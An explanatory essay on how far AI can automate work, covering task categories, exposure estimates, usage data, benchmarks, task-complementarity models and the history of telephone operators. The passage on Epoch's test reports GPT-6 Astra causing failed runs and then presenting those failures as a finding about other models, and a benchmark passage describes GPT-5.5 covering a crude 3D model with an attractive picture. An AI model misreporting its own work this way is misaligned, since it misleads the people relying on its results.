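For a firm, whether a machine can flag the cases it is likely to get wrong matters at least as much as how often it makes mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call this predictability and treat it as a separate part of reliability, alongside consistency and robustness to changed conditions. Suppose a machine misreads two cheques in every hundred. If it flags those two, a person handles only those exceptions; otherwise the bank must accept the errors or pay someone to check all hundred.

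The models in *Humanity's First Exam* expressed doubt or offered an alternative in only about 19% of the cases they failed, ranging from 7% for OpenAI's models to 39% for Anthropic's. Kelly and colleagues did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so an expression of doubt may be a weak sign of an error.

### Is "routine" still a useful category?

Several recent papers argue that the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks isn't enough. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that generative AI can follow implicit rules learned from data, and proposes separating simple tasks from complex ones and expert tasks from non-expert ones instead. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) proposes replacing the single distinction with several dimensions, including creativity, social intelligence and knowledge of the field. *Agentic AI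 and Occupational Displacement* (2026) goes further and argues that measures of exposure to AI have "upended" the account in which technology mainly replaces routine work, although it still analyses jobs task by task.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI on remote freelance work, argues that people who lost calculating jobs to the electronic calculator could retrain for work it couldn't do, but an AI with general abilities might be able to do the new work too. If so, new tasks would offset automation less than they have in the past. This argument concerns an AI that could do all current remote work, which is far beyond an agent that finishes 46% of its research tasks, and it doesn't cover work that someone has to do in person.

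The old category of non-routine work is still somewhat useful, because people still do such work, even if the tasks have changed. *Generative AI & Changing Work* (2025), a review of how skilled workers use generative AI, finds that some of them hand over abstract and creative tasks as well as routine ones. But they also take on new work that still needs human intuition, such as checking the output and fixing its mistakes.

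The category may also be a better guide to how reliably a machine does a task than to whether it can do it at all. On the 16-try measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 70% on visual ones, roughly the order one would expect from the 2003 paper. People found the rule-following questions harder than the visual ones. The gap is much smaller in the best model, at 98% against 90%, so it may not last. Where someone can write down the rules, a good reason to use a conventional program is that it will apply them the same way every time.

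### What could replace the old line?

An early candidate came from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who suggested in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought (quoted in Susskind). That nearly reverses the old line, since people do such tasks without knowing how. Ng never meant it as an upper limit, and a proof about prime numbers shows that AI can also do tasks that take people longer. His rule also doesn't address reliability, and many of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* concern things that people take in at a glance.

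Four other features of a task look more useful. One is the amount of example data, because a system that learns from examples needs a lot of them. Another is how easy it is to check the results, because easy checking makes an unreliable machine usable. For example, if a computer can verify every step of a proof, it does no harm for the AI to fail several times first.

The 2003 argument already included how much the setting varies, and it cited Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. In Autor's example, robots fit windscreens on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, but technicians replace broken windscreens because each repair is different. Firms can also redesign a setting to suit the machine.

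How reliable a machine has to be depends on how serious its errors would be. Rabanser and colleagues point out that safety-critical industries set targets for the probability of a catastrophic failure, but a shop doesn't need such a strict standard for getting the price of a tin of beans right.

These features give different predictions for a cashier, a call handler and a cleaner:

| Feature | Cashier | Call handler | Cleaner |
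|---|---|---|---|
| **Example data** | Plentiful for sales and product images, scarce for disputes | Plentiful if the firm records its calls | Scarce, since few people record how they clean |
| **Cost of checking** | Low for a price, higher for an item nobody scanned | Low for an account balance, high for advice | Low, but someone has to look at the room |
| **Variation in the setting** | Low for barcodes, higher for loose produce and customers | No physical setting, but callers can say anything | High, because rooms differ and people move things |
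| **Cost of an error** | Small for most items, large for alcohol sold to a child | From a repeated call to a wrongly refused claim | Usually small, apart from breakages and hospitals |

For the cashier, all four features favour automating the scanning and leaving the disputes and age checks to a person. The old distinction between routine and non-routine tasks predicts the same division.

The call handler's position changes most, because conversation is now one of the easier things to automate, judged by the example data available. The 2003 paper counted complex communication as non-routine, which should have protected the job. Whether a firm can safely automate a call depends more on what the caller wants. If a machine reads out a balance, the firm can check it against the account, but a customer who gets bad advice about a pension may not find out for years.

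A cleaning machine doesn't have to be very reliable, because missing a patch of floor does little harm. But there is little data to train it on, and it has to cope with whatever people have left lying around. Language models have helped much less with these problems than with automating the call handler's work, so cleaning is still hard to automate for much the same reasons as in 2003.

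## What share of tasks could be automated?

Published estimates of how much work machines could take over range from under 5% to more than half, mostly because researchers measured different things. Some counted jobs, some tasks and some wages. They also defined "could" differently, from requiring only that a suitable machine might exist one day to requiring that it would save a firm money now. Two estimates can therefore differ tenfold without contradicting each other.

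### Jobs at high risk

The most famous figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk.

Frey and Osborne started by labelling 70 occupations by hand, with help from machine learning researchers at a workshop in Oxford. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computers could do all of it and a 0 if not. They then took nine ratings from O*NET, the US government database that succeeded the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for things they expected to be hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical model on the 70 occupations to predict the label from the ratings, and used it to estimate a probability of automation for all 702 occupations. They counted everyone in an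 occupation that scored above 70% as being at high risk, including cashiers, who scored 97%.

The 47% is the share of American workers in occupations above that line, not a share of tasks. Frey and Osborne were estimating what would become technically possible, perhaps within a decade or two, not predicting that 47% of jobs would disappear.

The labelling is the weakest step, because any mistake in the 70 labels spreads to the other 632 occupations. *Behind the headline number*, a critique of the study, objects that the choice of which occupations were fully automatable was subjective. It also compares the probabilities with employment changes in each occupation between 2013 and 2018, and finds that the probabilities added nothing to an older measure of how routine each job was.

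Three years later, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2016) put the share at 9% on average across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. The figure was lower because of a change in method, not a finding that machines were less capable. The study used a survey in which workers reported what they did at work, so two people with the same job title could get different scores.

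Differences between workers in the same occupation matter a lot when any score above 70% counts as high risk. Suppose an occupation with 100,000 workers scores 75%, so all of them count as high risk. If half of them spend much of the day with customers, their own scores might fall to 60%, and the count would drop to 50,000. In an extreme case, Frey and Osborne gave shop assistants a 92% chance of automation, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 4% of them worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

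The 9% estimate still depends on the same 70 labels, because Arntz and colleagues worked out how individual tasks relate to automation by fitting a model to Frey and Osborne's scores. It also counts only jobs above the cut-off, so the share of jobs at high risk could be zero even if machines could do 60% of every job in a country.

### What "exposure" measures

Most estimates since 2023 are based on tasks instead of whole jobs. They report exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or greatly speed up. Exposure is based on ratings by people or models, not on observed use.

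*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) applied this to large language models. People and GPT-4 read O*NET's task descriptions and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without reducing quality. They judged separately the tasks that would need extra software built around the model, such as a program that lets it search a firm's records.

The study estimated that a language model alone could speed up about 15% of tasks, and that added software would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. About 80% of workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half exposed.

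The 80% figure is so much higher than the 15% figure because it counts every worker with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, which is a low threshold. Imagine ten workers with ten tasks each. If eight of them have one exposed task and the other two have none, then 80% of the workers meet the threshold, but only 8% of all tasks are exposed.

Exposure ratings are somewhat useful for predicting where AI will be used. *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), by Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, compared these ratings with how people had used the company's model, Claude. Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the observed tasks as exposed. But exposure has at least four faults as a measure of automation.

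It counts tasks a machine could take over together with tasks a person would do faster with a machine's help. If a machine cuts the time to write an email from ten minutes to five, a person still has to spend five minutes on it.

The raters also worked from one-line descriptions, and most hadn't done the jobs, so they had almost no way to see the exceptions. For example, "Answer customers' questions about their accounts" looks like one task, but the description doesn't show how many customers have two accounts under different names.

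A list of tasks doesn't record how many hours each one takes, so 50% of the tasks may take up 20% or 80% of the working day. Adding up exposed tasks also treats them as independent, which they often aren't.

Finally, exposure leaves out money. A task is equally exposed whether automating it would save a firm a million pounds or cost it one.

### Which tasks are worth automating?

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT tried to supply the missing costs, but only for computer vision, which is software that interprets images. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running such a system, and compared that with the wages the system would save.

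Their example is a small bakery, where bakers check by eye that ingredients haven't gone off. A camera system could do this, but checking takes up about 6% of a baker's work. A bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, would therefore save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across the American economy, they found that the vision tasks firms would save money by automating account for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks exposed to AI.

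Daron Acemoglu used that result the same year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He took about 20% of the economy's tasks as exposed, based on the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and assumed that 23% of those would be profitable to automate within ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6% of tasks

From this he calculated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over the whole decade.

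The 4.6% estimate is one of the lowest published, mainly because of the share of exposed tasks it treats as profitable to automate. That share is based on computer vision in the early 2020s, when a firm usually had to collect images and train a system for each task. A language model can do thousands of tasks before a firm adapts it, so adapting it to any one of them costs much less. If 50% of exposed tasks were profitable to automate, the estimate would be 10%, and if 80% were, it would be 16%. The exposure figure could also be out of date, since it relies on ratings from 2023.

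| Estimate | What they rated | Who or what judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations | Researchers labelled 70, a model scored 702 | 47% of US jobs at high risk |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual workers' jobs | A model using workers' own reports | 9% of jobs in 21 countries at high risk |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | People and GPT-4 | 15% of tasks, or 47–56% with added software |
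| Svanberg and colleagues | Vision tasks | People who knew the tasks, and a cost model | 23% of wages for exposed vision tasks |
| Acemoglu | All tasks, over ten years | A calculation from the two rows above | 4.6% of tasks |

### What people use AI for

Measuring actual use avoids guessing what a machine could do. The main source is Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses software to match Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. The edition covering November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) added measures of how complex each task was, how much autonomy the person gave Claude, and whether Claude succeeded. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) separates conversations with people from requests sent through Claude's programming interface. Those requests are probably the better sign of automation, because a firm's software often sends them without anyone reading each answer.

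Massenkoff and McCrory found that use lagged far behind exposure. By the ratings, a language model could speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but Claude's observed use covered only 33%. Programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation. Customer service representatives came second, largely because of automated traffic. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no measurable coverage.

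These figures come from one company's customers, so they leave out what people do with other models. They also don't measure how much of a task Claude did. A person who asks Claude to reword one reply to a customer may appear under the same task as a firm that has it answer every customer.

Surveys of adoption are even vaguer. Generative AI reached close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). That figure counts people rather than tasks, and it may include people who have used a chatbot only once.

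### Single tasks and whole projects

Another approach is to give an AI paid work and have people judge the result. The scores depend heavily on the size of the task.

GDPval, which OpenAI launched in September 2025, tests AI models on single tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons, and later models have done better. The occupations include customer service representatives, but the judges compare finished files, such as letters or spreadsheets, and the tasks don't include live calls with customers.

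Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, such as turning a scanned plan and some photographs into a floor plan and realistic pictures of a new bathroom. The projects came from freelancers on Upwork and took them a median of 11.5 hours, at a median price of $200. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. GPT-5.2 met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

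The best score has since risen sharply. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both companies have released stronger models since then, so the best score is probably higher now.

The same model may have scored 70.9% on one test and only 2.5% on the other because a project has many parts and the client needs all of them. Errors add up over the parts as they do over repeated tries. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each of ten parts right, only about 35% of its projects would be entirely correct. Scale Labs found that incomplete work was common, with missing or truncated files in 35.7% of the failures it analysed.

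This can't be the full explanation, because longer projects would then fail more often. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The type of work seems to matter more. Coding and digital art that would take a person hours may take a model minutes, while transcribing a piece of music is quick for a professional but something the models can't yet do. Many of the projects need 3D modelling, video or audio software, which current agents operate badly. Of the analysed failures, 45.6% were due to poor-quality work.

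A test at the research group Epoch AI shows more directly that AI models can score well without producing any work that is ready to use. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work by the standards for employees. The best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected all of the work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

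In the follow-up with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again none of the six met the standard. However, Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once a machine can do them makes automation look further off than it is.

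Automatic marking errs in the other direction, by overstating what AI can do. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and tuned it until its verdicts on older models matched those of people. On newer models it passed far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted only 6.25%. For instance, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which the judge could have detected only by opening the 3D file.

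None of these tests covers much service work. The freelance index leaves out physical labour and anything that needs direct contact with a client, including customer service. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index, GDPval and a third test. They concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession. This limit matters for jobs such as call handling, where the work is not well defined or self-contained.

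### A week of work, half the time

The evaluation group METR measures AI by the length of task it can finish, a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. For each model, it then fits a curve for how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter and would matter more to most employers.

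Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by November 2026 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That rate would multiply it by ten in a year.

The time horizon mostly reflects software work, where a computer can check the answer. The update by Kinniment and colleagues also included tasks that need judgment, and the models did much worse at those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff didn't consider any of the tests useful. Training helps explain the gap, because developers can easily reward a model for code that passes its tests but have no such signal for whether a research idea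 was worth pursuing.

A one-week horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do any job for a week. The method doesn't work on the freelance projects, because it assumes that longer tasks are harder.

### Which forecasts have events overtaken?

Frey and Osborne treated originality and social skill as barriers to automation, which looks wrong now that language models write advertisements and talk to customers. They also gave cashiers a 97% probability of automation, yet supermarkets still employ them thirteen years later, though in smaller numbers. They underestimated some of what machines would learn to do, and technical capability was a poor guide to how far shops would automate.

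The 2023 exposure study's 15% estimate is out of date because it describes a language model without tools, and firms can now buy models that search records and operate other programs. The 47–56% estimate, for models with added software, is more relevant, although the raters were imagining software that hardly existed at the time.

Forecasts of the time horizon have been both too low and too high. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra expected it to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours, about a working week. By early March a new model had already reached about 12 hours (margin of error 5 to 66), and Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Naam calculates that the *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, implied horizons at 80% success more than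 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report from their own work.

The input that has changed most is the cost of running a model. Svanberg and colleagues had calculated that even if costs halved every year, machines would not be the cheaper option for half of the vision tasks until 2026. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen much faster than that, and faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. Epoch AI estimates the drop at about 13-fold a year.

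The 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of running a model does weaken Acemoglu's 4.6% estimate, but less than it might seem to. A firm also has to pay to connect the model to its own systems, check its work and deal with its mistakes, and those costs don't fall as fast.

The best models also remain expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks can't justify the price of Fable 5.2. On the freelance projects, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project and succeeded on 15.8% of them. If it had spent the full amount every time, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancer. It often spent less, and a firm could reduce the cost further by giving it only the kinds of project it does well. But the firm would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

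### From exposure to automation: a call handler

Acemoglu's multiplication is a good way to think about a single job, as long as it includes reliability and adoption as well as cost. In an invented but plausible example, a call handler spends 40 out of 100 working hours answering simple questions about accounts and orders, 20 updating records, 30 on complaints and advice, and 10 in meetings and training new colleagues.

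Everything except the last 10 hours is exposed, since a language model could do it or greatly speed it up. That makes 90 hours.

Reliability also limits what the firm can automate. Suppose it trusts the machine with 30 of the 40 hours of simple questions, where the machine can check answers against the account, and with 15 of the 20 hours of record-keeping, but not with complaints or advice. That leaves 45 hours. The figure for record-keeping may be optimistic. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for updating customer records, among other things, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Changing an address is presumably easier than most of that test, but 40 minutes would be too long to keep a caller waiting.

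Some of the 45 hours aren't worth automating. If 9 of them concern old products that few customers still have, connecting the machine to the records for those products may cost more than it saves, as in the bakery. Excluding those 9 hours leaves 36.

Finally, not every firm will buy the machine. If the firms that buy it within five years employ half of all call handlers, the industry average is 18 hours.

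| Step | Share that passes | Hours left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 90% | 90 |
| Reliable enough | 50% | 45 |
| Worth the cost | 80% | 36 |
| Adopted within five years | 50% | 18 |

An exposure study would correctly report 90% for this job, and a study of actual use five years later would correctly report 18%.

Each percentage must be a share of the hours that passed the previous step. This is easy to get wrong when the percentages come from different studies. The main objection to multiplying exposure to language models by a cost figure from computer vision is that the two may not meet this requirement.

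The table also shows why cheaper models alone wouldn't transform the job. If the machine and its connections to the firm's records were free, every reliable hour would be worth automating, and the total would rise from 18 hours to 22.5. If the firm could instead trust the machine with 80% of the exposed hours, the total would rise to about 29. In practice, lower costs also improve reliability, because a firm that can afford to run the model several times and compare the answers can trust it with more hours.

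Even then, 18 hours out of 100 wouldn't mean 18% fewer call handlers. The calculation treats each hour as separate from the others, but a handler who takes over a call halfway through first has to find out what the customer has already heard from the machine.

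## Why does so much of a job remain when most of its tasks are automated?

Exposure figures translate directly into labour savings only under certain conditions. When those conditions hold, if a machine can do nine of a job's ten tasks and each task takes the same time, 90% of the labour is no longer needed and one person can do the work of ten. An invented example shows what happens when they don't hold.

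A job can be 90% exposed to automation and still need most of its workers. For example, an insurer might have ten claims handlers who spend 100 minutes on each claim, divided evenly among ten tasks. If a machine takes over every task except negotiating with the customer, each claim needs only 10 minutes of a person's time, and one handler is enough. But because the handler didn't do the other nine tasks, they may need another 10 minutes to read what the machine has done, so the insurer needs two handlers. If careful negotiation saves money, the insurer may want handlers to spend 40 minutes on each claim instead of 20, which requires four. If lower costs then let it cut its prices and win twice as many customers, it needs eight.

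In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. The economist Joshua Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, agrees that this could happen. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents could spend the time on strategy, and better, cheaper advice could attract more clients. But there could also be less legal work to do, and fewer lawyers. Gans argues that the outcome depends largely on how the tasks in a job relate to one another.

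### Tasks that multiply

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which the quality of each task in a job is multiplied by the quality of the others, instead of added. He named it after the O-ring, the type of seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in Alex Imas's newsletter, gives more everyday examples, such as a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

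In its simplest form, the model is:

Output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the quality of one task, from 0 for a complete failure to 1 for perfect work. If a worker does ten tasks at a quality of 0.95, output is about 0.60. Raising the quality of every task to 0.99 increases output by half, to about 0.90.

Multiplication also makes the tasks complementary, meaning that doing one better raises the value of doing the others well. If nine tasks have a quality of 0.90, improving the tenth from 0.90 to 1 raises output by 0.039. If the other nine have a quality of 0.99, the same improvement raises output by 0.091, more than twice as much.

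Autor applied this to automation in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. When a machine makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. In the insurer's case, a good negotiator is worth more once the machine reliably keeps track of the paperwork.

### Moving the freed time

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's multiplication of task quality to a single worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

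In their model, a worker with n tasks, h hours and skill a does each task at a quality of a × h/n. If machines take over k of the tasks, the quality of each remaining one rises to a × h/(n − k). In a simple case with three tasks, one unit of time and a skill of 1, the quality of each task equals the time spent on it. Without machines, the worker spends a third of the time on each task, and output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.037.

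If a machine of quality m takes over one task, the worker can spend half the time on each of the other two, so output is m × 1/2 × 1/2 = m/4. This is more than 1/27 whenever m is above 4/27, or about 0.148. A machine of quality 0.15 therefore raises output slightly, even though the worker's quality on the same task was 0.33.

| Tasks the machine does | Quality of each remaining task | Output | Output if m = 0.15 | Output if m = 0.5 |
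|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/27 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| One | 1/2 | m/4 | 0.038 | 0.125 |
| Two | 1 | m² | 0.023 | 0.250 |
| Three | No tasks remain | m³ | 0.003 | 0.125 |

The machine has to be better for each further task it takes over. Automating a second task raises output only if m is above 0.25. Automating the third raises output only if m is above 1, because by then the worker spends the whole day on that one task. This is one reason the last task can stay with a person long after the others have been automated.

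The example illustrates all three results that Gans and Goldfarb report. One is that a firm can't decide separately whether to automate each task, because automating one changes the return to automating the others.

Firms may also have to automate several tasks at once or none at all. Suppose m is 0.5 and each machine costs 0.10 units of output. One machine adds 0.088, so the firm would lose money on it. Two machines add 0.213 and cost 0.20, so the firm would gain. A cautious firm that tried one machine first would reject it, even though two would be profitable.

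The third result is that workers' income can rise under partial automation. After the firm pays for the two machines, 0.05 is left for the worker's pay and the firm's profit, compared with 0.037 before. The worker's share depends on how easily the firm could hire someone else.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures that add up tasks overstate displacement when tasks are complementary. This depends on the freed time being useful. Extra time may well improve a difficult negotiation, but it doesn't help with scanning a tin of beans. The model also measures output per worker, so the number of workers a firm needs still depends on demand, as it did for the weavers. According to Imas's essay, a price cut creates jobs only if sales rise by a larger percentage than the price falls.

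A field experiment in Singapore comes close to testing the focus mechanism. In *Automation Enables Specialization*, Gong and Png (2023) studied supermarket cashiers, who normally scan the shopping and then take payment. Some outlets had converted part of their checkouts so that cashiers only scanned and customers paid at self-service kiosks (NUSEconDigest, *How Does Automation Affect Worker Productivity?*, 2025). The researchers rotated cashiers between the two kinds of checkout, and the same people scanned more than 10% faster when they didn't have to take payment.

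Gong and Png ruled out two other explanations, that different customers chose the new checkouts and that the cashiers were improving with practice. They attribute the result to effort rather than time. At the ordinary checkouts, cashiers who scanned faster then took longer over the payment, as if effort on one task made the other harder. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people do a task better when a machine takes over another, but not that this protects jobs, because a shop whose cashiers scan faster and never take payment needs fewer of them for the same number of customers.

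### One check for several steps

The tasks in Gans and Goldfarb's model have no order, but in the chains of steps that Demirer and colleagues describe, where the human steps fall matters as much as how many there are.

Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the middle three steps as one chain, with the data scientist checking only the draft report. Fetching the data and building the analysis then count as automated, because nobody checks their results separately.

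Chaining automated steps together reduces the checking needed between them, but the chain works only if every step succeeds. If each step independently succeeds with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A five-step chain therefore succeeds about 59% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, and about 95% of the time when each step is 99% reliable.

Whether a chain saves time depends on how many attempts it takes. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, and the worker sends the work back until it is right. If each step has a 0.90 chance of success, a five-step chain fails about four times in ten but takes only about 17 minutes of checking on average (10 ÷ 0.59), compared with about 56 minutes if the worker checks each step separately. If each step has a 0.50 chance, the chain succeeds once in 32 attempts on average and takes 320 minutes of checking, compared with 100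 minutes for separate checks.

Two assumptions in this calculation favor AI. The first is that the person notices every failure, although an error in the data may be invisible in a well-written report. The second is that a new attempt has the same chance of success as the last one, although a model that makes the same mistake every time would never finish the chain.

In one of the paper's examples, the cheapest chain includes a step that a person does better. The three steps have these costs, which can be read as minutes:

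| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 0.90 |

If each step is considered separately, it is faster for the person to do the middle one, which takes 6 minutes. AI would need more than three attempts on average, and checking them would take almost 12 minutes. The person also does the first step, because checking AI's work on it takes as long as doing it. With AI doing only the last step, the total is 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the person checks only the end result, the total is 15.6 minutes, even though about three out of four attempts fail. The time is saved by avoiding the 25-minute check on the first step.

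### Why the position of the human steps matters

Demirer and colleagues also compare two workflows with the same four steps. AI does two of the steps fairly well, with a 70% chance of success, and does the other two badly. A person takes 8 minutes to do each of the easy steps. Checking AI's work on one takes 6 minutes per attempt, or 8.6 minutes on average once failed attempts are included, so an easy step isn't worth handing to AI on its own.

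If the easy and hard steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both, followed by one check. That takes 12.2 minutes on average instead of 16 by hand, and the total falls to 24.2. Both workflows have 50% exposure, but AI does half of the steps in the second and none in the first.

A person who makes a small decision in the middle of a process can slow automation more than someone who does a long task at the end, because the decision splits the process into two chains of steps, each of which needs its own check.

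The model also explains why the division of work can change suddenly when AI improves gradually. In another example from the paper, a workflow has one hard step that takes a person 6 minutes and one easy step that takes 8. Once AI's success rate on the easy step passes 50%, the firm gives that step to AI. The firm then changes nothing until the rate reaches roughly 92%, when it gives AI the hard step as well and keeps the person only to check the result.

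The time needed falls smoothly from 14 minutes at a success rate of 50% to about 10.3 at 92%, then falls to 4 minutes at 100%. The last 8 points of improvement save more time than the previous 42. Someone who watched this firm while the rate rose from 60% to 90% might reasonably conclude that the hard step was safe from automation.

### Do people use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two sets of data. The first consists of the tasks in O*NET, which doesn't record their order, so the researchers had a language model put each occupation's tasks into a plausible sequence. The second is a collection of process maps from the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members write down the steps of processes such as procurement and after-sales service in the order they do them. It contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups. The researchers identified the steps AI could do from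 the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, and the steps it was already doing from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude.

The model predicts that steps done with AI will appear next to each other. They do, but the runs are short, averaging 1.45 tasks in O*NET and 1.16 steps in the process maps. Both averages are higher than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random, but most steps done with AI still had a person's work on either side.

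It also predicts that the same kind of step is more likely to be done by AI if the steps next to it are. In the O*NET data, a task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if AI also did the task immediately before or after it. Much of that gap reflected differences between occupations, since office work involves more AI than roofing does. The gap was 4 to 6 points when comparing tasks within the same occupational group, or similar activities in different occupations. Whether AI did tasks two places away made no clear difference.

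The results for scattered steps are mixed. In the process maps, groups whose exposed steps were more spread out used AI for fewer steps, even when the share of exposed steps was the same. In the O*NET data, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the order of the steps matters most where someone has recorded it properly, which is plausible. But the AI labels in the process maps are a weakness, because they come from matching each step to the most similar O*NET task. After the matching, only 4% of steps counted as done with AI, compared with 13% in O*NET.

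All of these results are associations. Two neighbouring steps could both involve AI just because they use the same documents. The data also don't show whether AI did a step unsupervised or a person checked the answer, so they can't confirm that people skip the intermediate checks.

### Tasks that teach

People may also keep a task because doing it makes them better at another. Someone who has answered a few hundred simple questions about bills knows how the billing system goes wrong, which helps them handle complaints. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell give an example from their podcast, where it is hard to correct the transcript of a conversation without having taken part in it.

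Philip Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* models this kind of learning. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related ones has little or no effect on output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the tasks a machine can't do. Automating the rest of the group raises output more, because workers no longer need the practice and the firm can use the machines fully.

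This effect works against the focus mechanism, in which a worker always gets better at the remaining tasks by giving one up. Which effect is stronger should depend on the tasks. Taking payment teaches a cashier nothing about scanning, so the supermarkets in Singapore lost nothing by removing it. But a claims handler who never reads a claim form may get worse at negotiating, and the insurer could take years to notice because its current handlers learned by reading the forms themselves.

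Machines can also learn across tasks, using data from one task to help automate another. In simulations in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi and colleagues, 2026), this sharing raises the level of automation but doesn't change its long-run speed, which stays slow. Automation grows roughly with the logarithm of time, so it advances about as much between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10.

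### The telephone operators

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network for much of the twentieth century, is a good historical test because automatic switches existed long before the company used them. Its operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. Inventors had developed switches that could connect calls automatically by the 1890s, but AT&T began replacing its operators only around 1920 and didn't close its last manual exchange until 1978.

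In *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (2021), the economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the delay and found that connecting calls was tied to nearly every other part of the business. The company had built its operations around the manual switchboard, and it had to adapt both its organisation and the automatic equipment before the two could work together. Automatic switching was also profitable only in large markets at first, and it spread to smaller ones as the equipment became cheaper and service areas grew.

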